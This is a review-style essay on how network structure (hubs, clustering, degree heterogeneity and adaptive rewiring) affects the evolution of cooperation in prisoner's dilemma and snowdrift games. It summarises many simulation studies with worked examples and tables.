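A hub's neighbours depend less on it when they are also linked to each other, forming triangles. Suppose b = 1.5 and a hub with 20 cooperating neighbours has just switched to defection, which earns it 30. A neighbour with no other links earns 0 and is certain to copy the hub in the next round. A neighbour that is also linked to another cooperating neighbour of the hub earns 1 from that player and compares itself with the hub only half the time, so its chance of copying the hub is ½ × (30 − 1)/30, or about 48%. If the hub soon returns to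 cooperation, more of its neighbours will still be cooperating than if there were no triangles.

The same loss of hierarchy causes the collapse. Without much clustering, the best-connected players keep cooperating longest as b rises, as in BA networks, so cooperation declines gradually. On highly clustered networks, once defectors establish themselves, they spread among players of every degree at about the same time.

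However, clustering cannot replace links between hubs. Hubs are far apart in the chain-like network that Li and colleagues studied. Its clustering coefficient is 5/6, higher than any in the study by Assenza and colleagues, and it has the same γ of 3. Everyone cooperated on it up to b = 1.4, as on BA networks, but cooperation fell much faster at higher b.

Clustering also does not help under every way of counting payoffs. Iyer and Killingback grew networks by the same method as Assenza and colleagues, with clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.5, and found that clustering made no appreciable difference. They suggest that triangles help small groups of cooperators to form but leave fewer links between those groups, which keeps them from growing. They also used a different game, the donation game, in which a cooperator loses c to each defector it meets. The 2021 study of networks with identical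 degrees found that as S rose, the neighbours of cooperating hubs had more links to one another, but cooperation fell. Clustering around hubs therefore does not guarantee cooperation when the hubs are also closely linked to one another.

### What the degree distribution can predict

When payoffs accumulate, the degree distribution determines how much hubs can earn, but not whether they will cooperate. In 2006, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found different levels of cooperation on random scale-free and BA networks with the same degrees. Poncela and colleagues simulated reshuffled BA networks and found that permanent cooperators were even rarer than on Erdős-Rényi networks. Players who kept switching strategy made up most of the population on the reshuffled networks for b between 1.2 and 1.9. Kleineberg found, in a study of metric clusters, that the positions of the initial cooperators matter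 too.

Real networks have structure that neither the degrees nor the averages of r and C capture. Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, simulated the prisoner's dilemma on two real social networks and found very different levels of cooperation, which the networks' overall statistics could not easily explain. They attributed the difference to communities, which are groups with many internal links and few links to the rest of the network. The structure within communities and the connections between them accounted for how cooperation changed with the temptation to defect, and artificial networks with similar communities behaved much like the real ones.

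Where hubs have no income advantage, simple statistics do better. Iyer and Killingback tested their threshold on four real networks. If cooperators take over whenever b/c exceeds ⟨k⟩ − 1, then cooperation succeeds over a fraction 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1) of all cost-to-benefit ratios c/b between 0 and 1:

| Network | ⟨k⟩ | C | r | Predicted fraction | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthors in high-energy physics | 5.3 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.23 | substantial |
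| Internet | 5.4 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.23 | substantial |
| Coauthors in astrophysics | 23.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.05 | low |
| Facebook users in New Orleans | 47.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.02 | low |

The first two networks have nearly the same average degree and opposite degree correlations, yet both supported substantial cooperation. The two coauthorship networks have similar clustering and the same degree correlation, but very different average degrees and levels of cooperation. The prediction, which uses only the average degree, held reasonably well on all four networks.

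The degree distribution is least informative in the models where unequal degrees help cooperation most. In these models, hubs promote cooperation by earning more than their neighbours and being copied. This depends on which strategy the hubs start with, whether they can copy one another and whether enough players with few links follow them, none of which the degree distribution shows.

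## How does rewiring create degree heterogeneity, and does cooperation gain from it?

In most of the models so far, players could change only their strategies, but in models of coevolution they can also change their neighbours. They usually do this by rewiring, which means replacing a link to one player with a link to another. Rewiring keeps the average degree the same, but it can change how evenly the links are spread among players.

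When player A cuts its link to B and links to C instead, A keeps the same number of neighbours, B loses one and C gains one. A player therefore gains neighbours only when others choose it, and loses them only when others drop it. Suppose everyone starts with ten neighbours, half the players defect, and each neighbour of a defector drops it with 2% probability each round. On average, a defector then loses 0.2 links per round and a cooperator loses none. If the new partners are random players, everyone also gains an average of 0.1 links per round, so cooperators gain 0.1 overall and defectors lose 0.1. In their review *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, Gross and Blasius (2007) call this loss of neighbours a "topological punishment" of defectors.

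On its own, this process only gives cooperators more neighbours than defectors. Hubs appear when a few cooperators gain far more links than the rest because they have cooperated for longer, earn more or are easier to find.

### Leaders and cascades

Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel showed in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (2001) that hubs can arise even when cooperators never drop a neighbour. They placed 10,000 players, 60% of them initially cooperators, on a random network and had them play a near-weak prisoner's dilemma, in which two defectors earn 0.1 each. Payoffs accumulated, all players updated at once, and each copied its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more. With probability p, a defector with a higher-earning neighbour also replaced a link to another defector with a link to a random player, who might be a cooperator it could exploit.

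With an average degree of 8 and p = 1, the results were as follows. The leader is the cooperator with the most links.

| b | Share of cooperators, fixed links | Share of cooperators, rewiring | Links of the leader | Links of the best-connected defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 26 | 11 |
| 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 41 | 12 |
| 1.55 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 54 | 12 |
| 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 57 | 13 |
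| 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 72 | 14 |

Defectors create the leader as they search for new neighbours. Suppose a leader earns 40 from 40 cooperating neighbours, and a defector that has just dropped another defector happens to link to it. If the defector earns less than the leader, it copies the leader in the next round, and the leader then has 41 cooperating neighbours. If the defector earns more, the leader copies the defector instead. At b = 1.75, a defector needs 23 cooperating neighbours to earn more than a leader with 40, but only six to earn more than a leader with ten. Leaders are therefore most at risk while they have few neighbours.

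When a leader switches to defection, the players who copy it also defect, then the players who copy them, and defection cascades through the network. The defectors soon have few cooperators left to exploit. If a rich cooperator survives, it gains links as defectors search for new partners, and it becomes the next leader. In one run with p = 0.05 and b = 1.75, the population fell to mostly defectors around a single rich cooperator, and cooperation had begun to recover about 50 rounds later. If no cooperator survives, the defectors keep rewiring forever without finding one.

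The speed of rewiring affects how often this happens. With p near 1, the leader was generally the richest player and the population settled quickly. With p between 0.01 and 0.05 and a high b, the leader grew so slowly that defectors could overtake it, and large cascades recurred.

In the settled state, no two defectors are neighbours. Each defector exploits cooperators who earn less than it does, but these cooperators do not copy it because each has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the defector. Such imitation forms chains that lead up to the leaders. Defectors earned more than cooperators on average, so average incomes cannot explain why cooperation lasted.

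Zimmermann and colleagues tested the leader's importance by forcing players to switch strategy in a settled population. Switching an ordinary player usually had only a brief effect. When they switched the leader to defection, with b = 1.75 and p = 0.05, the share of cooperators swung widely before it recovered. Rare random switches did little harm, but more frequent ones made full defection more likely, because a new leader could be switched before cooperation had recovered.

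In a 2004 follow-up, *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel set the payoff between two defectors to zero and ran each case from 100 different starts. The average share of cooperators stayed above 0.8 for b between 1 and 2, whether p was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. These averages leave out the runs in which cooperators died out, which were more common when fewer players began as cooperators.

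The degrees became clearly more unequal than on a random network only when p was large. Even then, the proportion of players with many links fell exponentially, not as a power law. High cooperation at p = 0.01 therefore did not require a large increase in η. But η may not capture the effect of a few leaders, who can influence everyone while η stays almost as low as on a random network. In a population of 10,000 with an average degree of 8, a single leader with 72 links raises η by less than 0.01.

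Gross and Blasius question whether the dynamics sorts players into leaders and followers. The network eventually stops changing, so it may only preserve differences in degree that would otherwise be temporary. The experiments with forced switches show that leaders matter once they exist, but they do not rule out this possibility.

### How fast players must rewire

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, let cooperators rewire too, and varied W, the rate of link changes divided by the rate of strategy changes. At each event in the simulation, an individual tried to rewire a link with probability W/(1 + W) and otherwise had a chance to copy a neighbour. At W = 4, four in five events were rewiring attempts on average.

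All players prefer cooperators as neighbours, so the rule for a link depends on the strategies at its two ends:

- Two cooperators keep their link.
- If a cooperator A is linked to a defector B, A wants to leave and B does not. A succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(Π_A − Π_B))), where Π is the accumulated payoff, and then links to a random neighbour of B.
- If both defect, the same formula decides which of them keeps the link and redirects it to a neighbour of the other.

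Under this rule, a player can lose a link only while it defects, so a cooperator's degree can only grow. Players with many links are also more likely to gain new ones, because the new partner is chosen from the dropped player's neighbours and well-connected players are neighbours of more players. Preferential attachment produces hubs in BA networks in a similar way.

The simulations had 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, who all started with the same number of neighbours. Payoffs had a modest influence at β = 0.005. For example, suppose each player has 30 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, in the hardest game tested (T = 2, S = −1). A cooperator earns 15 − 15 = 0 and a defector earns 30, but the cooperator wins the contest over their link 46% of the time.

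This game is a donation game with b/c = 2. Without rewiring, cooperators died out. Under the rule b/c > k for regular networks with death-birth updating, cooperation would need a ratio above 30. With rewiring, cooperators took over the whole population once W exceeded about 4. The critical W was higher when players had more neighbours, because there were more links to change.

Degrees became unequal as soon as W was above zero. The differences were mild at W = 0.5, but above W = 3 some players had far more links than the average. The largest degree peaked near the critical W and was lower beyond it. Santos and colleagues explain that only a few cooperators survive near the critical W, so all the players leaving defectors compete to link to them, which turns them into hubs. When rewiring is faster, more cooperators survive and share the incoming links.

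Degrees were therefore most unequal where cooperation only just survived. When W was low, the most unequal networks appeared in the snowdrift game with a high T, where cooperators were a minority that defectors could not quite eliminate. In this model, unequal degrees indicate that cooperators are scarce and in demand as partners.

Santos and colleagues nevertheless think that the hubs help, because a network with cooperating hubs helps cooperation spread by copying. Their own test of β suggests that this help is limited. Lowering β weakens the hubs' advantage, since income then has less effect on whether players copy a neighbour, yet it also lowered the critical W. Even at β = 0.005, a player is only slightly more likely to copy a rich hub than a poorer neighbour. The probability is 59% for a neighbour that earns 70 more than the player, and 50% for one that earns the same.

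They also conclude that a fixed network with unequal degrees cannot sustain cooperation when the average degree is high, and that players must be able to change their links.

### Fast rewiring changes the game

The effect of rewiring is easiest to calculate when links change much faster than strategies. In the same year, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, studied a population in which any two players can form a link. Links between players with strategies i and j form at the rate αᵢαⱼ and break at the rate γᵢⱼ. The fraction of possible links that exist at any time then settles at

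φᵢⱼ = αᵢαⱼ / (αᵢαⱼ + γᵢⱼ).

Between changes of strategy, a player meets each type of partner in proportion to these fractions, so the population behaves as if everyone played everyone, with each payoff multiplied by the matching φ.

In their example, b = 1, c = 0.5 and both strategies form links equally readily, with α = 0.4. Links between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.1, mixed links at 0.8 and links between two defectors at 0.32. The fractions are then 0.62, 0.17 and 0.33, and the payoffs change as follows:

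| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, original game | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Defector, original game | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperator, fast rewiring | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Defector, fast rewiring | 0.17 | 0 |

Fast rewiring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which defection gives the higher payoff only against a defector, whenever r > c/b. The quantity r = (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC measures how much more often cooperators meet each other than they meet defectors. Here r is 0.73 and c/b is 0.5.

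Cooperators then earn more than defectors once their share exceeds

(1 − r)c / (r(b − c)),

which is 37% with these rates. Simulations of 100 players who started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors agreed with the theory over a much wider range of speeds than the limit would suggest. The condition on the starting share may also explain why models with rewiring so often start with half or more of the players cooperating.

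In this example, when the 100 players are split evenly between the two strategies, a cooperator has about 39 neighbours and a defector 25. Cooperators make up 79% of a cooperator's neighbours, compared with 33% of a defector's. With accumulated payoffs, cooperators earn more than defectors if b/c is above 1.7. If payoffs are averaged, so that extra links bring no advantage, b/c must be above 1/(0.79 − 0.33), or about 2.2. Extra links therefore lower the threshold somewhat, but cooperators can earn more without them because more of their neighbours cooperate. If everyone interacted with everyone, defectors would earn more at any b/c.

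Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, found the same in a model based on this one. Cooperation evolved even when they divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, which removes most of the hubs' advantage on fixed networks.

The theory depends on the chosen rates. In the example, a link between cooperators lasts eight times as long as a mixed link. In their review *Coevolutionary games*, Perc and Szolnoki (2009) warn against rules that favour cooperators almost by definition, since defectors should be as skilled at choosing partners as cooperators are. Cooperators are attractive partners for both cooperators and defectors, so a preference for them is plausible, but a model that assumes long-lasting links between cooperators cannot show that such links will arise.

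*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* by Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) replaces cutting and forming links with a gradual change in their strength. Each player has a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. The strength of the link between two players quickly settles at the average of their levels, so it is 1 between full cooperators, ½ between a full cooperator and a defector, and 0 between defectors. Putting these values into the formula of Pacheco and colleagues gives r = ½ and a threshold share of cooperators of c/(b − c). Russell and colleagues found the same lower limit in their own analysis. They proved that average cooperation never falls when b ≥ 3c and the starting share of full cooperators lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). With b = 5c, this range is 25% to 75%.

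This model has no hubs. If half the players cooperate fully and half defect, a cooperator's total link strength is three times a defector's, and η is only 1.25, the same as for an Erdős-Rényi network with an average degree of 4.

Differences in link strength can still favour cooperation. Without random changes of strategy, the players' levels of cooperation converge to a single value x. A player that then becomes slightly more cooperative than the others gives up more but also strengthens its links. Its payoff is proportional to (xᵢ + x)(bx − cxᵢ), where xᵢ is its own level of cooperation. At xᵢ = x, this payoff rises with xᵢ only if b > 3c. If payoffs were averaged over link strength, the player's payoff would be bx − cxᵢ, and it would always lose by cooperating more. In a uniform population, the gain therefore comes entirely from having stronger links. In simulations with small random changes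 of strategy, the population drifted towards more cooperation with b = 4c, but towards defection on a complete network with fixed links.

### Limiting the growth of hubs

If hubs cause cooperation, preventing hubs from growing should reduce cooperation. Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016), in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, compared players who could find new partners anywhere with players who could look only nearby. The 400 players lived on a lattice and started with 12 partners each. Their links to the four nearest were permanent, but they could replace the others. When they did, they dropped the partner who had cooperated least often and so had the lowest reputation. With probability 0.1 they chose the unlinked player within their range who had the highest reputation, and otherwise they picked one at random.

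Players who could look only nearby had at most 24 possible partners, because a new partner had to be within three steps. Since players had 12 partners on average and at least four each, η could not exceed about 1.7. Cooperation rose at first but failed in the long run. When players could look everywhere, at a small cost for each new link, cooperators attracted partners from the whole population, became hubs and prevailed. Cooperation also prevailed when half the players began with the short range and half with the unlimited range, and players copied their neighbours' ranges along with their strategies.

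Khoo and colleagues attribute the difference to the cap on degree. But a wider range also lets a cooperator leave a neighbourhood full of defectors and find distant cooperators, which would help even if nobody became a hub. Separating the two effects would require keeping the wide range while limiting the number of partners. Each comparison also shows only a single run, although the researchers found similar results for many combinations of parameters when range and strategy evolved together.

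Wide-ranging cooperators were sometimes needed only temporarily. At a higher cost-benefit ratio, they helped cooperation evolve but later switched to looking nearby, which was free. When reputations were easy to learn, they drove the defectors to extinction and were then replaced by cooperators who looked nearby.

Players can also escape defectors by moving away. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, placed players on a lattice with some empty sites and linked each to those on adjacent sites. Rewirers tended to replace a link to a defector with a link to a random player, while migrants tended to move to a random empty site and link to the players next to it. Both groups were more likely to react the more defecting neighbours they had.

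Cooperation died out when everyone migrated, even in the snowdrift game, but reached intermediate or high levels when everyone rewired. Both migrants and rewirers get away from defectors, but a migrant also loses its links to cooperators, whereas a rewirer keeps them and can accumulate more. Where cooperation was high, cooperators had clearly more links than defectors, and their neighbours were mostly cooperators.

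Cooperation was highest in a mixture of rewirers and migrants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that migration mixes the population a little while rewiring produces networks with very unequal degrees, which they link to high cooperation. They did not test this explanation, and rewiring changed who players' neighbours were as well as how many they had. Low population density also prevented cooperation from spreading, even though players could still rewire.

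### Agents that learn whom to keep

Players in the models above copy their neighbours, but the agents in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* by Weng and Lee (2025) learn from their own results. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, updates the estimate after every round and usually takes the action with the highest one. These agents learned separately for each neighbour, so an agent could cooperate with one and defect against another. Periodically, an agent who had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could drop that neighbour, a choice it also made by learning, and look for a new partner with similar habits to its own.

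The 50,000 agents started on a power-law network with γ = 3 and an average degree of 4. The payoffs were T = 1 + D, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −D, which is a donation game with b/c = (1 + D)/D. The outcome depended on how often agents could rewire:

| Chance to rewire | Cooperation | Role of degree |
|---|---|---|
| every round | above 90% for most values of D up to about 0.18 | hubs cooperate fully |
| every 100 rounds | drops sharply, especially above D = 0.15 | hubs no longer drift towards cooperation |
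| every 10,000 rounds | partly recovers when D is small | recovery mainly among hubs |

At D = 0.18, b/c is about 6.6, so this is a much milder dilemma than the one Santos and colleagues used. Weng and Lee describe the hubs as anchors that stabilise cooperation. These hubs must work differently from hubs in imitation models, because nobody copies a hub here, and an agent's total income does not affect what it learns about each neighbour. The networks also had unequal degrees from the start, and the study did not compare them with networks of equal degrees. It shows that hubs cooperate more when rewiring is frequent, but not that other agents cooperate because of them.

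### Cooperation on random networks that keep changing

A stronger test changes the links while leaving the degree distribution almost unchanged. *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2009) did this with a rule that treats cooperators and defectors alike. A player that adopts a new strategy loses all its links except the one to the player it copied. Every τ rounds, each player forms a link to a random player. Anyone who reaches 500 links is replaced by a newcomer with the same strategy and one link. The 10,000 players started on a random network with an average degree of 4. They played the weak prisoner's dilemma and updated their strategies by proportional imitation, using accumulated payoffs.

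Every run ended with a single strategy. Cooperators won every run up to b = 1.1 at τ = 1, up to b = 1.6 at τ = 10 and up to b = 2.2 at τ = 70. The degree distribution stayed roughly like that of a random network throughout, including at τ = 70 for both b = 1.6, where cooperators always won, and b = 2.7, where defectors always won. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that heterogeneity cannot explain the gain in cooperation.

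Their explanation is that the rule creates groups that compete with each other. Suppose b = 1.5 and a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours receives a new link to a defector whose three other neighbours all defect. The cooperator earns 3 and the defector 1.5, so when the two compare payoffs, the defector copies the cooperator with probability (3 − 1.5)/(1.5 × 4), or 25%. The new cooperator then loses its defecting neighbours but keeps its link to the player it copied, which now earns 4. Each conversion to cooperation raises the converter's payoff in this way. A defector that converts a poorer cooperator instead loses the 1.5 it earned from that neighbour, because linked defectors earn nothing from each other.

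If new links are rare enough, repeated conversions leave nearly isolated groups whose members all share one strategy. Groups of cooperators keep their income, while groups of defectors have nobody to exploit. When new links reconnect the groups, cooperators spread. At high τ, the share of cooperators rose in steps, with pauses of about τ rounds. With τ = 1, new links arrived too fast for the groups to separate, and defectors could exploit cooperators in mixed groups. Beyond τ = 70, the highest b that cooperators could withstand fell slightly, because the longer pauses gave defectors more time to take over groups that were not fully isolated.

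A few hubs can still form in these models. Szolnoki and Perc (2009), in *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks*, applied the same rule to all three dilemmas. At τ = 500, cooperators took over for every T up to 2 in the weak prisoner's dilemma, and they lost the stag hunt only when T was high and S was below −0.6. Szolnoki and Perc note that adding links slowly also allows a few highly influential players to emerge, with many more links than most. The degree distribution may hide such players, as it can hide a leader in the model of Zimmermann and colleagues.

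At τ = 1 in the snowdrift game, cooperation rose and fell in regular waves for some payoffs. Clusters of cooperators formed around these well-connected players and broke up when the players reached 500 links and were replaced. Defectors then gained ground until new hubs had grown. In a different model, from *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2008), players gain links by passing on their strategy, and cooperation does best with an intermediate limit on players' degree.

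## When does the heterogeneity produced by changing links undermine cooperation?

Rewiring can give a few players far more neighbours than the rest, and under weak selection unequal degrees make cooperation harder. This suggests that letting players choose their partners could make a network so unequal that cooperation collapses. Researchers who study changing links usually argue instead that this inequality helps cooperation. Khoo and colleagues list the unequal degrees produced by partner switching among the features that favour cooperation, and Zhang and colleagues, who compared rewirers with migrants, agree.

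A model supports the claim that unequal degrees make cooperation collapse if degrees become more unequal as links change and cooperation falls because of that inequality. Rewiring undermines cooperation only if fewer players cooperate than on the original fixed network. If cooperation rises, but by less than it would have with more equal degrees, inequality has only reduced the benefit of rewiring.

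The approximate formula of Wang and colleagues provides a check on the weak-selection argument. When players change their links, the degree distribution often becomes roughly exponential, so the number of players with k neighbours shrinks by a constant factor with each extra neighbour. For such a distribution, η is at most about 2. In a population of 1,000 with an average degree of 10, raising η from 1 to 2 raises the threshold b/c only from 10.2 to 10.4. Even one hub linked to everybody else would bring η to about 11 and the threshold to about 12.5. The effect is larger in small populations, such as the networks of 100 players described earlier. Wang and colleagues derived the formula for fixed links, so these figures are only a guide, but they give little reason to expect cooperation to collapse in a large population. Most models in which cooperation declines as links change use stronger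 selection.

### Hubs that grow too far apart

In 2008, Szolnoki and colleagues studied a weak prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains a neighbour whenever another player copies its strategy. The players began on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and the model used accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation. Each new link was permanent and connected the copied player to a random neighbour of one of its neighbours. Once any player had k_max neighbours, all link formation stopped, and strategies continued to change on the resulting network.

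On the bare lattice, cooperators died out at b = 1.115. With k_max = 50, 66% of players cooperated at b = 1.24, and some cooperators survived almost up to b = 1.5. During the first 100 rounds, however, cooperation fell slightly faster with new links than on the bare lattice, because successful defectors gained more neighbours to exploit. It recovered once those neighbours had copied the defectors, who then earned nothing from them.

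The limit on degree had a best value. For b = 1.15, 1.2 and 1.28, cooperation was highest when k_max was between 50 and 70, and it declined at higher limits. Degrees were still very unequal there, so Szolnoki and colleagues looked at where the influential players were. They called a player influential if it had more neighbours than anyone who could copy it directly. At b = 1.2 they found three different patterns:

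| k_max | Influential players | Their neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | many | small, on a nearly homogeneous network |
| 50 | fewer | larger, with considerable overlap |
| 200 | very few | very large and separate |

Separation from other hubs protects a defecting hub for the same reason that a single hub does badly on a fixed network. Even with few cooperating neighbours left, the defecting hub earns more than any cooperator with only four neighbours. At b = 1.2 it needs four cooperating neighbours to do so, which is 8% of the neighbours of a hub with 50 links but only 2% for a hub with 200. Only a cooperating hub earns enough to convert it, and at k_max = 200 the defector has no cooperating hub among its neighbours.

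To test this explanation, Szolnoki and colleagues counted how often influential players copied each other's strategies at b = 1.28. As k_max increased, this number rose and fell in almost the same way as the share of cooperators. The two could still have a common cause, since both depend on the shape of the network. But the result agrees with Rong, Li and Wang's 2007 finding that there was less cooperation on fixed scale-free networks when hubs linked mainly to players with few neighbours and so became isolated from one another.

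This model offers only limited support for the claim. Cooperators still did better with a limit of 200 than on the original lattice, so the very large hubs reduced the benefit of new links but did not cancel it. The decline is also partly due to a rise in average degree, since players add links and never drop any, and a higher limit lets them add more. When k_max approaches the size of the population, the network becomes nearly well mixed, and cooperators can hardly survive even at low b. The peak at a moderate limit resembles the one Fu and colleagues found when they varied the number of hubs on fixed networks.

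The speed of link formation mattered less. When a successful player gained a link only with probability q, cooperation was highest at intermediate q and declined slightly as q approached 1. Szolnoki and colleagues suggest that cooperating hubs then have too little time to convert new neighbours before the next ones arrive. This decline almost disappeared at very high b, because the final shape of the network mattered more than the early contest.

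Networks that grow can become even more unequal. In their review, Perc and Szolnoki describe a model by Poncela and colleagues in which each newcomer links to two existing players and may prefer those with high payoffs. When payoffs strongly influence the choice, the network becomes scale-free, and "super-hubs" can attract most of the links. Average cooperation in this model was high even when b was large, although cooperators mostly had middling degree and were not the largest hubs. Perc and Szolnoki caution that such star-like networks may protect cooperation less reliably than fixed scale-free networks do. Despite the high average, cooperation that depends on one or two players could collapse if they switch to defection, as the cascades of defection after the loss of a leader show.

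### Too many new links

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, added links at a fixed rate. Their 10,000 players also started on a square lattice and played the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs. After every round, m new links appeared between players who were not yet neighbours. The chance that a player with payoff f received one was proportional to

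1 − λ + λf.

At λ = 0, every player is equally likely to receive a link, but at λ = 0.99, a player who earns 4 is 397 times as likely to receive one as a player who earns nothing.

Raising λ made degrees more unequal and increased cooperation. This contradicts the claim, because links appeared at the same rate in each case. Zhang and colleagues had thought defectors might benefit more, since they earn the most early on. Instead, defecting hubs ran out of neighbours to exploit and then copied cooperators, as they do on fixed networks.

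Raising m gave a different result. At low b, many new links increased cooperation. At high b, cooperation was greatest when m was about 3, lower at m = 1 and lowest at m = 9. Zhang and colleagues argue that too few links prevent strong hubs from forming, while too many connect the chosen players so widely that the differences between them shrink and the population approaches well-mixed conditions. On this account, cooperation declines at high m because the network loses heterogeneity.

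The explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it mainly by reasoning and does not show how the degrees changed with m. The average degree certainly rises faster when m is large. Each new link adds two to the sum of all degrees, so over 10,000 rounds the average grows by 18 neighbours with m = 9 and by two with m = 1. A higher average degree makes it harder for cooperators to keep mainly to one another, whether or not the degrees become more equal, so cooperation declines because there are too many links rather than too much inequality.

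Starting with more cooperators did not always help cooperation. With λ = 0.99 and m = 3, cooperators could hold out when they began as 20% of the population. They took over completely across a wider range of b when they began as 60%, but did worse again when they began as 80%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that defectors thrive when there are many cooperators to exploit, and add that this needs further research. The linking rule may contribute. At b = 1.5, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6, while a cooperator with the same neighbours earns 4, so the defector is about 1.5 times as likely to receive a new link. Defectors therefore have the best chance of becoming hubs early on when they start among many cooperators.

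### Removing the hubs

If inequality caused the decline, cooperation should recover when the largest hubs disappear. In *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, Perc (2009) tested this on fixed networks. He deleted players from BA networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 4 before the game began, either at random or by repeatedly removing whoever had the most neighbours. The remaining players accumulated payoffs and updated their strategies by proportional imitation.

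Deleting up to 6% of the players at random made almost no difference in the weak prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, deleting the 3% with the most neighbours (150 players) eliminated 87% of the cooperators at b = 2, but did less damage at low b. In the snowdrift game, deleting these hubs did almost no harm when the cost of cooperating was a small part of the benefit, slightly increased cooperation at intermediate costs, and greatly reduced it when the cost was close to its maximum.

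Perc links the decline to the variance of the degrees, which stayed almost constant under random deletion but fell quickly when hubs were removed. He also uses percolation theory to estimate that these networks split into isolated pieces once about 2.8% of the players with the most neighbours are gone. By then, cooperation at high b had fallen about as far as it would, so fragmentation may explain part of the loss. On a BA network of this kind, the best-connected 3% of players hold about a fifth of all link ends, so deleting them also removes roughly a third of the links.

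Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013), in *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, kept the numbers of players and links constant, which largely removes the last two explanations. They also started from BA networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 4. After each round of the weak prisoner's dilemma, they replaced either a random player or the largest hub with a newcomer who had a random strategy. They then reattached the departing player's links, either to random players or preferentially to those with many neighbours.

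| Who leaves | Where the new links go | Final network | Degree correlation | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random player | well-connected players | some hubs remain | negative | highest of the four |
| random player | random players | no large hubs | positive | lower |
| largest hub | well-connected players | no large hubs | negative | low even at small b |
| largest hub | random players | no large hubs | near zero | lowest |

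Cooperation was higher on the original BA network with fixed links than under any of the four processes, but that comparison is not quite fair, because no newcomers with random strategies disturbed the fixed network. Among the four, cooperation was highest where degrees remained most unequal, whatever the correlation between neighbours' degrees. Two of the processes led to negative degree correlation, and one of them had far more cooperation than the other. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that the survival of the hubs matters most and that who links to whom is secondary when the network keeps changing.

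In these experiments, links changed because players came and went, not because they chose partners. *Coevolution of game and network structure* (2009) comes closer to partner choice. Each player kept four fixed local links and could redirect a fifth, long-range one. When players redirected it without regard to payoffs, the network's structure stayed the same and cooperation did not rise. Cooperation rose only when they considered payoffs, which allowed cooperators to gain many links. This result cannot separate the effect of hubs from the effect of better partners, since payoff-based choice produces both, and Szolnoki and Perc's group-forming model shows that cooperation can rise without hubs. But in the 2009 model, too, the change that made degrees more unequal came with more cooperation.

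### Collapses that need no hubs

Rewiring can also make cooperation unstable. Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2010), in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, simulated the snowdrift game with 100,000 players and an average degree of 20. Two cooperators earned 0.6 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator earned 0.2 and the defector earned 1. At each step they picked a random link. With probability p they moved one end of it to a random player, and otherwise one of the two linked players copied the other.

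Players judged a strategy by the average payoff of everyone in the population who used it. If a link was to move, the player with the more successful strategy usually kept it, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αd)),

where d is the difference between the average payoffs of the two strategies. The same formula, with β in place of α, decided who copied whom. With α = 30 and β = 0.1, a difference of only 0.1 lets the more successful side keep the link 95% of the time, but has almost no effect on copying.

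When rewiring was slow, or when α was small, cooperators and defectors coexisted at steady levels. When rewiring was both fast and selective, the share of cooperators oscillated. At still higher p, long periods of almost full cooperation alternated with sudden outbreaks of defection.

The cycle starts when cooperators happen to earn slightly more than defectors. Cooperators then keep most of the contested links, so more links join two cooperators. This raises cooperators' payoff further, and cooperation spreads. But once almost everyone cooperates, a player who switches to defection can earn 20, 1 from each of its 20 neighbours, while a typical cooperator earns 12. Defectors now keep the contested links, and when a cooperator and a defector compare strategies, both end up defecting about 69% of the time. Defection spreads until defectors mostly meet one another and their average payoff falls,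 and the cycle begins again.

In the limit of an infinite population, the system spends longer and longer near full cooperation once p passes a second threshold. With strongly selective rewiring, that threshold is about 0.952, which means 20 of every 21 events are rewiring. Each copying event changes the type of about 20 links and each rewiring event changes one, so at this threshold the two processes alter links equally fast. In a finite population, chance eventually sets off another outbreak of defection. Outbreaks come at irregular intervals, which are longer in larger populations. Populations of 100 or fewer, however, can reach full cooperation and stay there.

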